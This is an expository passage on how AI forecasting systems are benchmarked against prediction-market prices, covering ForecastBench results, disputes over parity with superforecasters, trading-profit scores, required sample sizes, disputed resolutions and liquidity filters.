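In the much larger ForecastBench comparison, 527 entrants had answered at least 50 resolved market questions as of August 11, 2026. Dominus resampled each entrant's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average edge over the market price depended on chance, then corrected for running 527 tests by limiting the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entrants were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

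Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The 95% interval for the edge runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403 for Cassi's system and from 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters. Dominus estimates that if the 90 entrants not clearly worse than the price had no real edge, chance alone would put about two of them above it, which matches the data. The individual p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters, 0.004 and 0.017, are still some evidence of an edge, because other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests.

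Dominus describes the 442 as scoring worse than the price "they were handed", but the test uses the due-date price, so an entrant who copied the older freeze value from the prompt could count as significantly worse without having made any bad adjustments. Dominus compares the 273 entries on the public leaderboard with both prices, and finds that 239 scored no better than the due-date price and 204 scored no better than the freeze value. The stale price in the prompt could therefore explain the shortfall of 35 entries but not of the other 204.

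The count does not separate thin markets from busy ones. ForecastBench's questions include play-money markets and polls, where a good forecaster should most easily beat the baseline, yet most entrants still failed to. Bridgewater's researchers had found the same in the original 2024 results, where the best overall model scored 0.109 on 76 market questions, worse than the 0.096 scored by the price in its prompt.

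### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute made its parity claim in July 2026 in response to Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The claim rests on a statistical test of whether each AI system was as accurate overall as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system.

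None of these p-values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a high p-value does not establish equality, because a test with few outcomes can miss real differences. Two equally accurate forecasters can also both do worse than the market price, as most ForecastBench entrants did.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, cited randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, in which teams outperformed individuals, to support its objection to the 2024 human forecasts. It also doubted that the market questions tested judgment. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, something anyone could track in a sports database. This criticism matters because the institute had argued that market questions are the better test of human-like skill, since dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data.

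Good Judgment relied most on the Financial Times test of Federal Reserve rate decisions since November 2024, in which the AI system matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, but this is weak evidence that their forecast was better. If the market was at 92%, a forecast of 100% has the better expected Brier score only if the true chance was above 96%, and a single cut cannot show that it was. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the whole test covers about a dozen decisions.

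Metaculus has newer human forecasts, made on the same questions as the AI systems and in the same period. Good Judgment cited Metaculus in July as reporting that its professional forecasters led by a large margin. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the difference between a team of the ten best bots and the professionals for six seasons, on a scale where 0 is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
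|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The large margin had disappeared by spring 2026. In summer, the professionals' lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. These scores don't use market prices, so thin trading cannot distort them.

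Opinion has shifted since July. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, withdrew an earlier view that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

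### Trading profit as a score

Some benchmarks also measure how much money a model would have made by betting against the market. For a forecast f, a price m and an outcome o, the edge on one question can be written as

edge = 2 × (f − m) × (o − m) − (f − m)².

The product (f − m) × (o − m) is the profit from buying f − m contracts at price m and holding them until resolution, where a negative number of contracts means selling. The edge is twice that profit, minus a penalty that grows as the forecast moves away from the price. Any forecaster with a positive average edge would have made money by betting this way at the quoted prices, but some forecasters with a negative average edge would have made money too.

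When each bet is the same size, a model's expected return depends on whether its forecast is on the right side of the market price, not on how far the forecast overshoots. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 60%. A model that forecasts 95% is off by 35 points and one that forecasts 49% is off by 11, so the second has the better expected Brier score. But betting on the first forecast means buying YES, which returns $1.20 per dollar on average, while betting on the second means buying NO, which returns $0.80.

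Bridgewater's liquid questions show the same split. The weight that minimises the combined Brier score equals the average profit from these bets divided by the average value of (f − m)². With a weight of 0.33 and an edge of −0.0152, the average value of (f − m)² must be about 0.045, so the system's forecasts were typically about 21 points from the price. The average profit was about 1.5 cents per question. The system had a worse Brier score than the market, but it could have made money by trading on its forecasts at the quoted prices. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that a real trader could not ignore trading costs.

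#### A profit that exists only at the quoted price

Suppose the best bid for a contract is $0.14, so that the midpoint is $0.18, and sellers offer

- 20 contracts at $0.22,
- 50 contracts at $0.28,
- 300 contracts at $0.36.

The true chance is 30%, and a model has estimated it perfectly. The table shows the model's expected profit on a $100 bet under four methods of calculation.

| Method | Contracts bought | Money spent | Expected payout | Expected profit |
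|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything at the midpoint | 556 | $100.00 | $166.67 | +$66.67 |
| Buy everything at the best ask | 455 | $100.00 | $136.36 | +$36.36 |
| Take the offers in order until the money runs out | 297 | $100.00 | $89.00 | −$11.00 |
| Take only offers below $0.30 | 70 | $18.40 | $21.00 | +$2.60 |

A benchmark that uses the midpoint would report an expected return of 67% on $100. But a trader could expect to earn at most $2.60 from these offers, because only 70 contracts are on sale for less than they are worth. The model's forecast is the same in every row.

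Halldórsson's trading simulation shows that an AI forecaster's profit at quoted prices may be too small to cover trading costs. The simulation used a regression to combine the six models' forecasts with the market price, then bought one contract per market at each of three stages. It earned 9.8 cents per trade on the data used to fit the regression. When Halldórsson refitted the regression without the market about to be traded, the profit fell to 0.7 cents. Always buying whichever side cost more than $0.50 earned nearly four times as much in total. These profits assume that the trader can buy at the market price. In Dubach's data the median spread was 3.8 cents, so a buyer at the ask would pay about 1.9 cents above the midpoint, more than the regression's 0.7-cent profit.

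#### Prophet Arena and PolyBench

In Prophet Arena, every model bets $1 on every contract, on the side its forecast favours at the quoted prices. A return of 1.00 means breaking even. GPT-5 had the highest return of the 23 models, 0.943, a loss of about 6 cents per dollar. Bets based on the market baseline returned 0.899. A model can forecast well and still lose money, because the YES and NO prices usually add up to more than $1. If they add up to $1.10 and match the true probabilities once scaled to sum to 1, a bet on either side returns $0.91 per dollar on average. Returns fall as spreads widen, even if the forecasts are equally good. Prophet Arena does not check whether enough contracts were on offer at the quoted price, though that matters little for a $1 bet.

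In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) simulated trades against recorded order books. They collected snapshots of 38,666 Polymarket markets between February 6 and 12, 2026, and gave seven models the order book and recent news for each of about 5,100 markets that later resolved. A model could skip a market. If it bought, the simulation staked up to $10 in proportion to the model's stated confidence, taking the cheapest offer first and then moving to higher-priced ones.

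| Model | Share of trades won | Average stated confidence | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 86% | +17.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 86% | +6.2% |
| Trinity-Large | 42.7% | 87% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 84% | −11.4% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 59.1% | 86% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 84% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 81% | −25.2% |

Only two of the seven models, MiMo and Gemini, made money, and neither profit is statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues report each model's average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which was 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Multiplying these ratios by the square root of the number of trades (5,100) puts the average returns about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero, below the usual threshold of about 2. Both figures are probably too high, because many contracts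 depend on the same event. Much of the gains came from a few winning bets on unlikely outcomes, which returned more than 1,000%. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are far too consistent to be luck.

PolyBench's best models did better than Prophet Arena's even though its simulation charged them realistic prices. This doesn't show that trading costs are unimportant, because the benchmarks differ in exchange, topics, models and dates, and PolyBench let models skip markets they were unsure about. PolyBench's trades were also very short, since its annualized returns are about 365 times the plain ones, which implies that a typical trade settled within about a day.

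Limited liquidity reduced returns as stakes grew, with everything else held the same. The two profitable models kept most of their returns at up to $100 per trade. As stakes approached $1,000, returns shrank sharply because the orders used up the cheapest offers and the rest were filled at worse prices. MiMo's returns held up until about $500, while Gemini's profit disappeared at smaller stakes.

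Cheng and colleagues scored only markets with an order book, and only 49% of the snapshots included one, so this test leaves out the thinnest markets. A midpoint-based score could still have shown profits for a model in the remaining snapshots, where the simulation had no offers to trade against.

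## Scoring against outcomes: what it fixes and what it costs

The Brier score compares a forecast only with the outcome, so a wide spread, a stale quote or a manipulated price cannot affect the score unless the manipulator changes the event itself. When forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by Brier score gives the same order as ranking them by their edge over any market price, so a benchmark that needs only a ranking can ignore the market.

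A benchmark scored against outcomes can use questions that few people trade. Paleka and colleagues found that in every month from July 2024, more than half of the Manifold questions that resolved had fewer than 12 forecasters. A filter on participation discards these questions, though many are reasonable tests. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used no markets in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their AI agents wrote 1,499 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts, and other agents later looked up the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on these questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179.

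Such scores are hard to interpret without a reference. In the test by Li and colleagues, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on Polymarket questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. Always forecasting the sample's overall share of yes outcomes would have done worse, scoring about 0.216. But three of the models had listed training cutoffs later than June 2025, so they may have seen some of the answers. Without market prices, the study also cannot show how much better a good forecaster would have done. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports that GPT-4o ranked first among 130 model set-ups on market questions in ForecastBench's July 2024 round, with a score of 0.100, but the market price did better, at 0.069.

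Ranking by Brier score also breaks down when forecasters answer different questions, and Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench dropped the plain score for this reason. In its paper on frontier models, Vaticinus Research compared 23 superforecasters who each answered 20 to 56 market questions from the July 2024 round. One ranked fifteenth by Brier score but first by edge, because the market had also done badly on that person's questions. Another ranked fourth by Brier score and twentieth by edge.

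### How many outcomes an edge needs

For a price m, a forecast f and an outcome o, the edge on one question is

(m − o)² − (f − o)² = m² − f² − 2 × (m − f) × o.

Only o is uncertain. It is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its variance is q(1 − q), and the variance of the edge is

4 × (m − f)² × q(1 − q).

In the earlier example of a thin market, q is 0.30, the price is 0.375 and the model's forecast is 0.275. The variance is 0.0084, which gives a standard deviation of 0.092, about eighteen times the expected edge of 0.005. To have an 80% chance of detecting that edge with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs

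(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0084 / 0.005² ≈ 2,600

independent questions. ForecastBench issues 250 market questions a round, so this would take more than ten rounds even if every question resolved.

The formula has a simpler form. Let h be the number halfway between the price and the forecast, here 0.325. The expected edge equals 2 × (m − f) × (h − q), so m − f cancels and the required number of questions is

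7.85 × q(1 − q) / (h − q)².

To find out which of two forecasts is better, a researcher therefore has to find out whether events happen more or less often than the midpoint between them. In the example, that means distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 32.5%. If a liquid market had priced the same event at 0.32, the midpoint h would be 0.2975, and showing that the market was slightly better than the model would take about 264,000 questions. Even a forecaster who knew q exactly would need about 1,200 questions to show an edge over the thin price and about 16,500 to show one over the liquid price.

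This noise remains when two AI forecasters are compared without a market. The same formula applies, with the second forecast in place of the price. If one model forecasts 0.275 and the other 0.35, it takes about 10,500 questions to show that the first is better. Bosse and colleagues give the example of distinguishing a correct forecast of 70% from a mistaken one of 60%, which takes about 660 questions by the same formula.

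Comparing forecasters question by question still helps, because a raw Brier score is noisier than a difference between two scores. For the forecast of 0.275, the variance of the raw score is 0.0425, five times that of the edge. Li and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models on the questions both had answered. On about 1,500 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, a statistically significant difference, but a difference of 0.004 between two versions of Claude Sonnet was not significant.

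*Foresight Arena* derives the same variance and uses it to plan a benchmark, assuming coin-toss questions, a 15-point gap between forecast and price, and a one-sided test. Under these assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392, and an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567. A two-sided test would need about 27% more. The planned evaluation has about 350 forecasts per agent, and its results so far are simulated. In the simulation, three agents designed to be better than the market had edges between 0.003 and 0.005, none of them statistically significant.

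The paper suggests scoring only markets where an agent clearly disagrees with the price, to gain statistical power. Disagreement alone does not add power, because a wider gap raises the expected edge and its standard deviation in the same proportion. Power depends on how far h lies from q.

ForecastBench's leading entries have far fewer outcomes than these figures require. The interval that Dominus calculated for the superforecasters' edge implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. The superforecasters have 57 resolved questions, but with that much noise it would take roughly 1,500 to tell their edge of 0.0173 from the 0.0220 of Cassi's system, even if Cassi's true edge were known exactly.

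### Linked questions and repeated dates

These calculations assume that each outcome is a separate draw. Many questions share a cause, such as an election or a war, and a forecaster who misjudges the cause will be wrong on all of them together. If questions come in groups of k, and the edges within a group have a correlation of r, then N questions carry only as much information as

N / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

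independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,600 questions in the example become about 9,800. Removing duplicates is not enough. Bosse and colleagues found no duplicates when they checked pairs of questions within each topic, but 121 of their questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could have decided many of them.

Forecasts of one question on several dates also share an outcome. If a model is above the price on five dates and the event happens, it gains on all five, so the five forecasts count for little more than one. Bridgewater's test on liquid markets had 1,610 forecasts but only 322 outcomes, and its system's Brier score was 0.015 worse than the price's. A rough calculation, which uses the market's Brier score to approximate the average q(1 − q), puts that loss at 4.3 standard errors if all the forecasts were independent, but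 at a borderline 1.9 if only the 322 outcomes were.

### Questions that resolve early

Outcome scoring has to wait for questions to resolve, and the newest models have the fewest resolved questions. Vaticinus counted about 250 resolved market questions in each ForecastBench round from 2024 and 2025, but only 40 to 100 in rounds from 2026. Rankings based on so few questions can reverse quickly. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. That board covers only dataset questions, which resolve sooner than most market questions.

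Waiting for outcomes also changes which questions are scored. Among the market questions that the superforecasters answered, the price was on average 33 points away from 50% for resolved questions and 25 points away for open ones. The resolved questions were therefore easier, and a forecaster's record on them may not carry over to the rest.

A worse bias comes from contracts of the form "Will this happen by December 31?" They can resolve yes at any time, but they resolve no only at the deadline. Suppose a benchmark has 100 such questions with a one-year deadline, each with a true chance of 30%, and the events that happen are spread evenly over the year. After six months, 15 questions have resolved, all yes.

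| Forecast on every question | Brier score after six months (15 yes) | Brier score after the deadline (30 yes, 70 no) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The exaggerated forecast scores far better at six months but worse at the end. Comparing it with the market does not fix this. If the price was also 30%, the forecaster who said 60% has an edge of +0.33 at six months and −0.09 after the deadline. Questions about whether something will last, such as whether a minister will stay in office until December, have the opposite bias, because they can resolve no early but yes only at the end.

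Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the evaluation date. A live benchmark can follow the same rule by ignoring each question's result until its deadline. Bosse and colleagues did something close to this, asking for questions due by the end of 2025 and looking up all the answers in January 2026. The drawback is that a question with a 2030 deadline contributes nothing until 2030, so the score measures skill at short-range forecasting.

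### Disputed and mistaken resolutions

An outcome score depends on the outcome being recorded correctly. Polymarket gets its outcomes from UMA, a blockchain system in which someone posts a deposit and proposes an answer. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, it becomes final. If a dispute persists, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

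That paper puts the share of UMA proposals that someone disputes at about 1.5%. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found a lower rate on Polymarket itself, with 558 disputes among 140,582 events by October 2025, or 0.4%. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reported more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first part of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. The disputed events that Wen and colleagues counted had attracted $972 million in trading, so a benchmark that favors heavily traded markets may include disputed ones more often than the 0.4% rate suggests.

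Many disputes are about the wording of the question. One market with over $200 million in trading was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, traders disagreed about whether this was a suit, and the vote resolved the market to no. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran, when the two countries had announced only an interim agreement. A market's structure can also rule out the right answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that when Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won the 2024 World Blitz chess title, Polymarket's rules allowed a yes resolution for only one of them.

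The voters may also have money at stake. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. The Defiant also reports that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract.

Reversing an outcome changes a forecaster's edge on that question by twice the difference between the forecast and the market price. If they are 10 points apart, the edge changes by 0.20, and the average over 57 questions changes by 0.0035. That is three quarters of the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Errors that favour neither side average out over thousands of questions, but a benchmark with a few dozen outcomes should check each disputed outcome.

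Mistakes also change which forecast is best. If a share η of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round, an event with probability q resolves yes with probability

q + η × (1 − 2q).

If 5% of questions resolve incorrectly, an event with a 2% chance resolves yes 6.8% of the time, so a forecaster who correctly says 2% has a Brier score 0.0023 worse on average than one who says 6.8%. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Paleka and colleagues show that under this score, when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best forecasts stay between 2η / (1 + 2η) and 1 / (1 + 2η), where η is the error rate. At a 5% error rate, that range is 9% to 91%. Traders have a reason to allow for resolution errors, because their contracts pay on the official resolution. A model that forecasts the event itself may score worse than the market on a disputed question even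 if it judged the event correctly.

Questions outside markets have similar problems. Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and they estimate that about 4% of their own needed annulment. Their expert checked 100 of the automated answers and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have annulled. Checking took 13 minutes per question, so checking the whole set would take about 325 hours. The system mainly used Gemini 3 Pro to resolve questions, and that model also had the best forecasting score. If it misread a question the same way in both roles, the error would have counted in its favour.

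Screening out questions likely to cause disputes is difficult. Wen and colleagues showed language models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, and the best model told them apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did better at judging disputes that had already begun. With web access limited to information from before the vote, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final decision in 232 of 259 cases. A benchmark could run the same check and flag the cases where the model disagrees, about a tenth, for human review.

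Even without a dispute, a Polymarket market resolves some time after the first web report that satisfies the contract's rule, so *Whether Is Not When* (2026) dates each event by that report. Scoring only forecasts made before the report would exclude forecasts made after the answer was public.

### Bold bets that win by luck

Suppose one event, hidden from all forecasters, affects every question in a benchmark. Paleka and colleagues model the event as a fair coin toss. Each question has a 2/3 chance of resolving yes if the coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. The honest forecast is 50% on every question, and a market with no better information would also be priced at 50%. The paper scores forecasters with the logarithmic rule, and the table gives the corresponding expected Brier scores.

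| Forecast on every question | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never comes first in a long contest, because whichever way the coin lands, one of the two bold forecasters guessed it correctly. When it lands heads, the forecaster who said 2/3 also beats the market by 0.028, a larger edge than Cassi's. Adding questions makes this lucky edge look more convincing. On 250 questions, a test that treats them as independent puts the edge 2.8 standard errors above zero, although the strategy loses to the market on average. Dominus's intervals have the same weakness, because they come from resampling questions one at a time.

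Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning, not the accuracy of each answer. AI models can top a leaderboard without any such intent, because if hundreds of them lean in different directions, some will lean the right way. It is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, because their answers to related questions often contradict one another. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that a single election affects only one of them. ForecastBench's two-week spacing between rounds does not achieve this on its own, since many consecutive rounds precede the same election.

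### Whether a forecast adds information to the price

Someone who can already see the price may want to know whether a forecast would improve on it. Vaticinus tests this by fitting outcomes twice. The price-only fit is the regression that Le used to measure calibration,

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price,

and the combined fit adds a term c × log-odds of the forecast. For each fit, the researchers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened and average this over the questions. The added information is the combined fit's average minus the price-only fit's, in units called nats. A gain of 0.09 nats means that the probability given to the actual outcome rose by about 9% on average, and a gain of 0.001 nats means about 0.1%.

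Adding forecasts as an extra term never worsens the fit to the data used for fitting, even if the forecasts are random numbers. With N questions, useless forecasts improve the fit by an expected 1/(2N), which is 0.002 nats for a model with 250 questions and 0.018 for a superforecaster with 28. Vaticinus therefore subtracts this expected gain.

Over 25 ForecastBench rounds, the models gained an average of 0.0046 nats before this correction and 0.0012 after it. The 23 superforecasters gained an average of 0.109 before it and 0.091 after, about 75 times the models' corrected gain. Vaticinus also scored both groups on the same 56 questions, where the superforecasters gained 0.084 nats and the models lost 0.003. The 95% interval for the difference, from 0.004 to 0.177, barely excludes zero. Outside teams' systems, some of which search the web, gained an average of 0.0040 nats, but almost all of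 that came from their best round.

The human result comes from one round in 2024 and from the superforecasters who answered at least 20 market questions. Vaticinus confirmed the models' result by fitting on half of the questions and testing on the other half, but the superforecasters had answered too few questions for this check.

The age of the price also affects the comparison. Vaticinus reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on the 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. The most likely explanation is that Vaticinus used the freeze value, which was ten days older. Superforecasters, unlike a model without web access, could read news from those ten days, and the test would count that news as information they had added.

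A noisy price makes a positive result easier to get even when it is up to date. Suppose half of the questions have a best probability of 20% and the other half 40%. If the market prices them correctly, a forecast based on the same evidence adds nothing. If a thin market prices all of them at 30%, a forecaster who can tell the two groups apart adds 0.024 nats, twenty times the models' average, using only public evidence. For small errors, the most that such a forecaster can add is approximately

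e² / (2 × q(1 − q)),

where e is the market error. The price-only fit can correct a consistent bias through a and b, but it cannot correct errors that vary at random from one question to the next.

By this approximation, if q(1 − q) averages 0.1, the superforecasters' gain of 0.091 nats implies that prices were typically about 13 points from the probabilities their information supported. That is a large error for prices that Vaticinus calls liquid, and ForecastBench's market questions include play-money markets and polls. Poor prices do not explain why the models gained nothing on the same 56 questions, because the models could have exploited those errors too. The result is good evidence that superforecasters added more than the 2024 models did, but weaker evidence that they could add as much to the price of a busy market.

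The test also gives credit to forecasts that would be poor by themselves. The combined fit rescales each forecast, so a model that is far too confident can still score well if it leans in the right direction. Bridgewater's system had a worse Brier score than the price on liquid questions, but a weighted average of the two scored better than the price alone. This test would have counted that as added information.

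### The question each score answers

Someone choosing between two AI forecasters needs their Brier scores on the same questions and can ignore the market price. A person who already relies on a thin market and is considering consulting an AI system as well needs to compare the system with that market. This comparison is useful even when the market's error is large, because the person would otherwise use that price. But it is misleading for a developer to present the system's edge over the thin market as evidence of general forecasting skill, because the system might lose to a liquid market on the same events.

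Foresight Arena and Vaticinus disagree about what a leaderboard should publish. Foresight Arena reports the Brier score and the edge, reasoning that policymakers care about calibration and traders about beating the market. Vaticinus would report the Brier score and the added information, and would never rank forecasters by edge, because on shared questions this gives the same ranking as the Brier score. Vaticinus is right about the ranking, but an edge of zero means the forecaster matched the market's score, and the Brier score alone has no such reference point. GPT-4o's Brier score of 0.100 in the July 2024 round looks respectable alone, but the market price scored better, at 0.069.

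Dominus proposes marking on the leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price, so that readers could see which entrants had improved on the price they were given. How hard that score is to beat depends on the prices behind it. If they come from neglected markets, a model could beat it with quite ordinary forecasts.

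## Choosing and building a baseline when markets are thin

An evaluator can leave out thin markets, correct their prices, or compare the forecaster with something other than a market. Most evaluators leave them out with a volume filter. The filter changes which questions are in the test and can also change the share that resolve yes.

### Liquidity filters in use

ForecastBench prefers actively traded questions, but Karger and colleagues give no threshold. Within each platform they also draw evenly across topics, so a topic with few busy markets supplies about as many questions as elections do. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) also filters by volume without stating a threshold. Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, required at least $1,000 of volume, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) required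 $50,000. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces Polymarket-Sim, a benchmark that uses volume to choose 30 questions each day that are due to resolve the next day. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), a study of forecasting errors in language models, set no minimum.

| Test | Volume required | Trading counted | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
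| ForecastBench | Active trading preferred | Before the question set is built | Even draws across platforms and topics |
| *AIA Forecaster*, liquid set | 5,000 contracts | Whole life of the market | Open at least a week; politics, economics, finance and AI only |
| Lightning Rod Labs | $1,000 | Up to the forecast date | Price from 0.05 to 0.95; due within a month |
| Karkar and Chopra | Not stated | Probably the whole life of the market | Six topics; a language model judges quality |
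| *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* | $50,000 | Probably the whole life of the market | Even spread of prices and topics; no multi-candidate events |
| *Foresight Arena* | Not stated | Previous 24 hours | Forecasts sealed until the deadline |

Karkar and Chopra began with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. Many were useless as tests, such as one about a daily coin flip and another about whether its own market would close above 50%. The volume filter and a language model that sorted questions by topic cut the set to about 700. The remaining questions included one about whether a particular Manifold user would be active on the site again before April, since a personal question can attract many bets. A second check by a language model cut the set to 392, and they tested 150 of these.

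Their six topics were politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics, with no obvious place for medicine or climate. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* targeted 150 resolved climate markets from 2023 to 2025 but found only 100 that passed its other filters, even without a volume minimum.

Many useful questions have no active market. Bosse and colleagues generated questions such as whether the International Monetary Fund would complete a review of its loan to Pakistan by the end of 2025. Few people would bet on that, but a company with suppliers in Pakistan might want a probability. AI forecasts are probably most useful for questions that have no good market price, and a liquidity filter removes those questions.

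Lightning Rod's price band removes markets that are settled but still open, which the company says are common on Polymarket. It also removes real long shots, including many of the rare disasters that governments care about. The band would remove about half of ForecastBench's market questions, because their prices are within five points of 0 or 1. The questions that remain are harder. The market's Brier score was 0.170 on Lightning Rod's 251 questions, compared with 0.077 for ForecastBench's due-date price.

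Keeping only markets within a price band can also select for pricing errors. Suppose each thin market in a group has a true chance of 4%, and noise puts its price at 2% or 6% with equal probability. The prices are right on average, but a 5% minimum keeps only the markets priced at 6%, so every remaining price is two percentage points too high.

### Why lifetime volume leaks the outcome

Filtering markets by lifetime volume changes the share that resolve yes, because lifetime volume includes later trading that the outcome attracts. Suppose 1,000 markets are all correctly priced at 10%. The 100 events that happen make news, and 80 of those markets eventually reach the filter's $50,000 minimum. Of the 900 markets on events that don't happen, 180 reach it. Of the 260 markets that pass the filter, 31% resolve yes.

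A forecaster who said 30% on every question would have an edge of −0.040 on the full set and +0.043 on the filtered set, although neither the forecasts nor the prices have changed. The evaluator can avoid this shift by counting only volume up to the forecast date. Lightning Rod did so because it chose its questions and collected its forecasts on the same day, July 25, 2025. Even with a volume threshold of $1,000, the market beat every model in that test, including the best, Lightning Rod's own, which scored 0.199.

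Rules about dates can leak the outcome too. *AIA Forecaster* excludes markets that were open for less than a week. If open time is measured up to the actual resolution, a year-long contract is excluded if its event happens on the fourth day but kept if the event never happens.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* uses the last midpoint more than 24 hours before the resolution event, which can make accurate prices look too low. Suppose there are 100 one-year contracts on events that happen without warning, each with a 30% chance, and the 30 events that happen are spread evenly over the year. A correct price starts at 30% and falls towards zero as the deadline approaches. It averages about 17% on the day before each of the 30 events, and is close to 0 on the day before the deadline for the other 70 contracts. The recorded prices therefore average 5%, but 30% of the contracts resolve yes,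 so a market that was right every day appears to be 25 points too low. Choosing the forecast date in advance, without reference to when the event happened, removes this bias.

### Repairing a thin price

#### Limits on spread and depth

Instead of filtering by volume, an evaluator can check the order book when the forecast is made. If the spread is at most five cents and the best probability estimate lies inside it, the midpoint is off by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. The evaluator can also check whether the book is deep enough to make correcting a larger error profitable. If 1,000 contracts are on offer, spread evenly over five cents, a trader who spots a five-cent error can earn about $25, which would cover the $5 of research assumed earlier.

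These limits do not catch every bad price. A long-dated contract can trade steadily with a one-cent spread while its price is still biased by forgone interest. Order books are also hard to reconstruct later, so the evaluator usually has to record them live. Polls such as Metaculus have no spread, so the closest substitutes are the number of forecasters and the time since the last forecast.

#### Averages over time

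Averaging several days of prices reduces random error but makes the baseline less current. If last trades bounce between the two sides of a 15-cent spread, each has an expected squared error of 0.0056 from the bounce alone. Averaging seven independent daily readings cuts this to 0.0008. If news moves prices at the rate implied by ForecastBench's two prices, using older readings adds about 0.0014, so the average is much better than a single trade. With a four-cent spread, the bounce adds only 0.0004, which is less than the error from using older readings, so averaging makes the baseline worse.

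Averaging the price over one hour would have cut the brief 44-point attack on George W. Bush's 2004 contract to about two points. It would do little about the price pushes on Manifold, most of which lasted more than a week. A longer average doesn't help if nobody trades for seven days, because all seven daily readings are the same old price.

#### Recalibration by topic and time to resolution

If past prices for a topic have been consistently too close to 50%, an evaluator can move new prices away from 50% with the regression Le fitted. Using a more flexible method, Le found that Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents resolved yes about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

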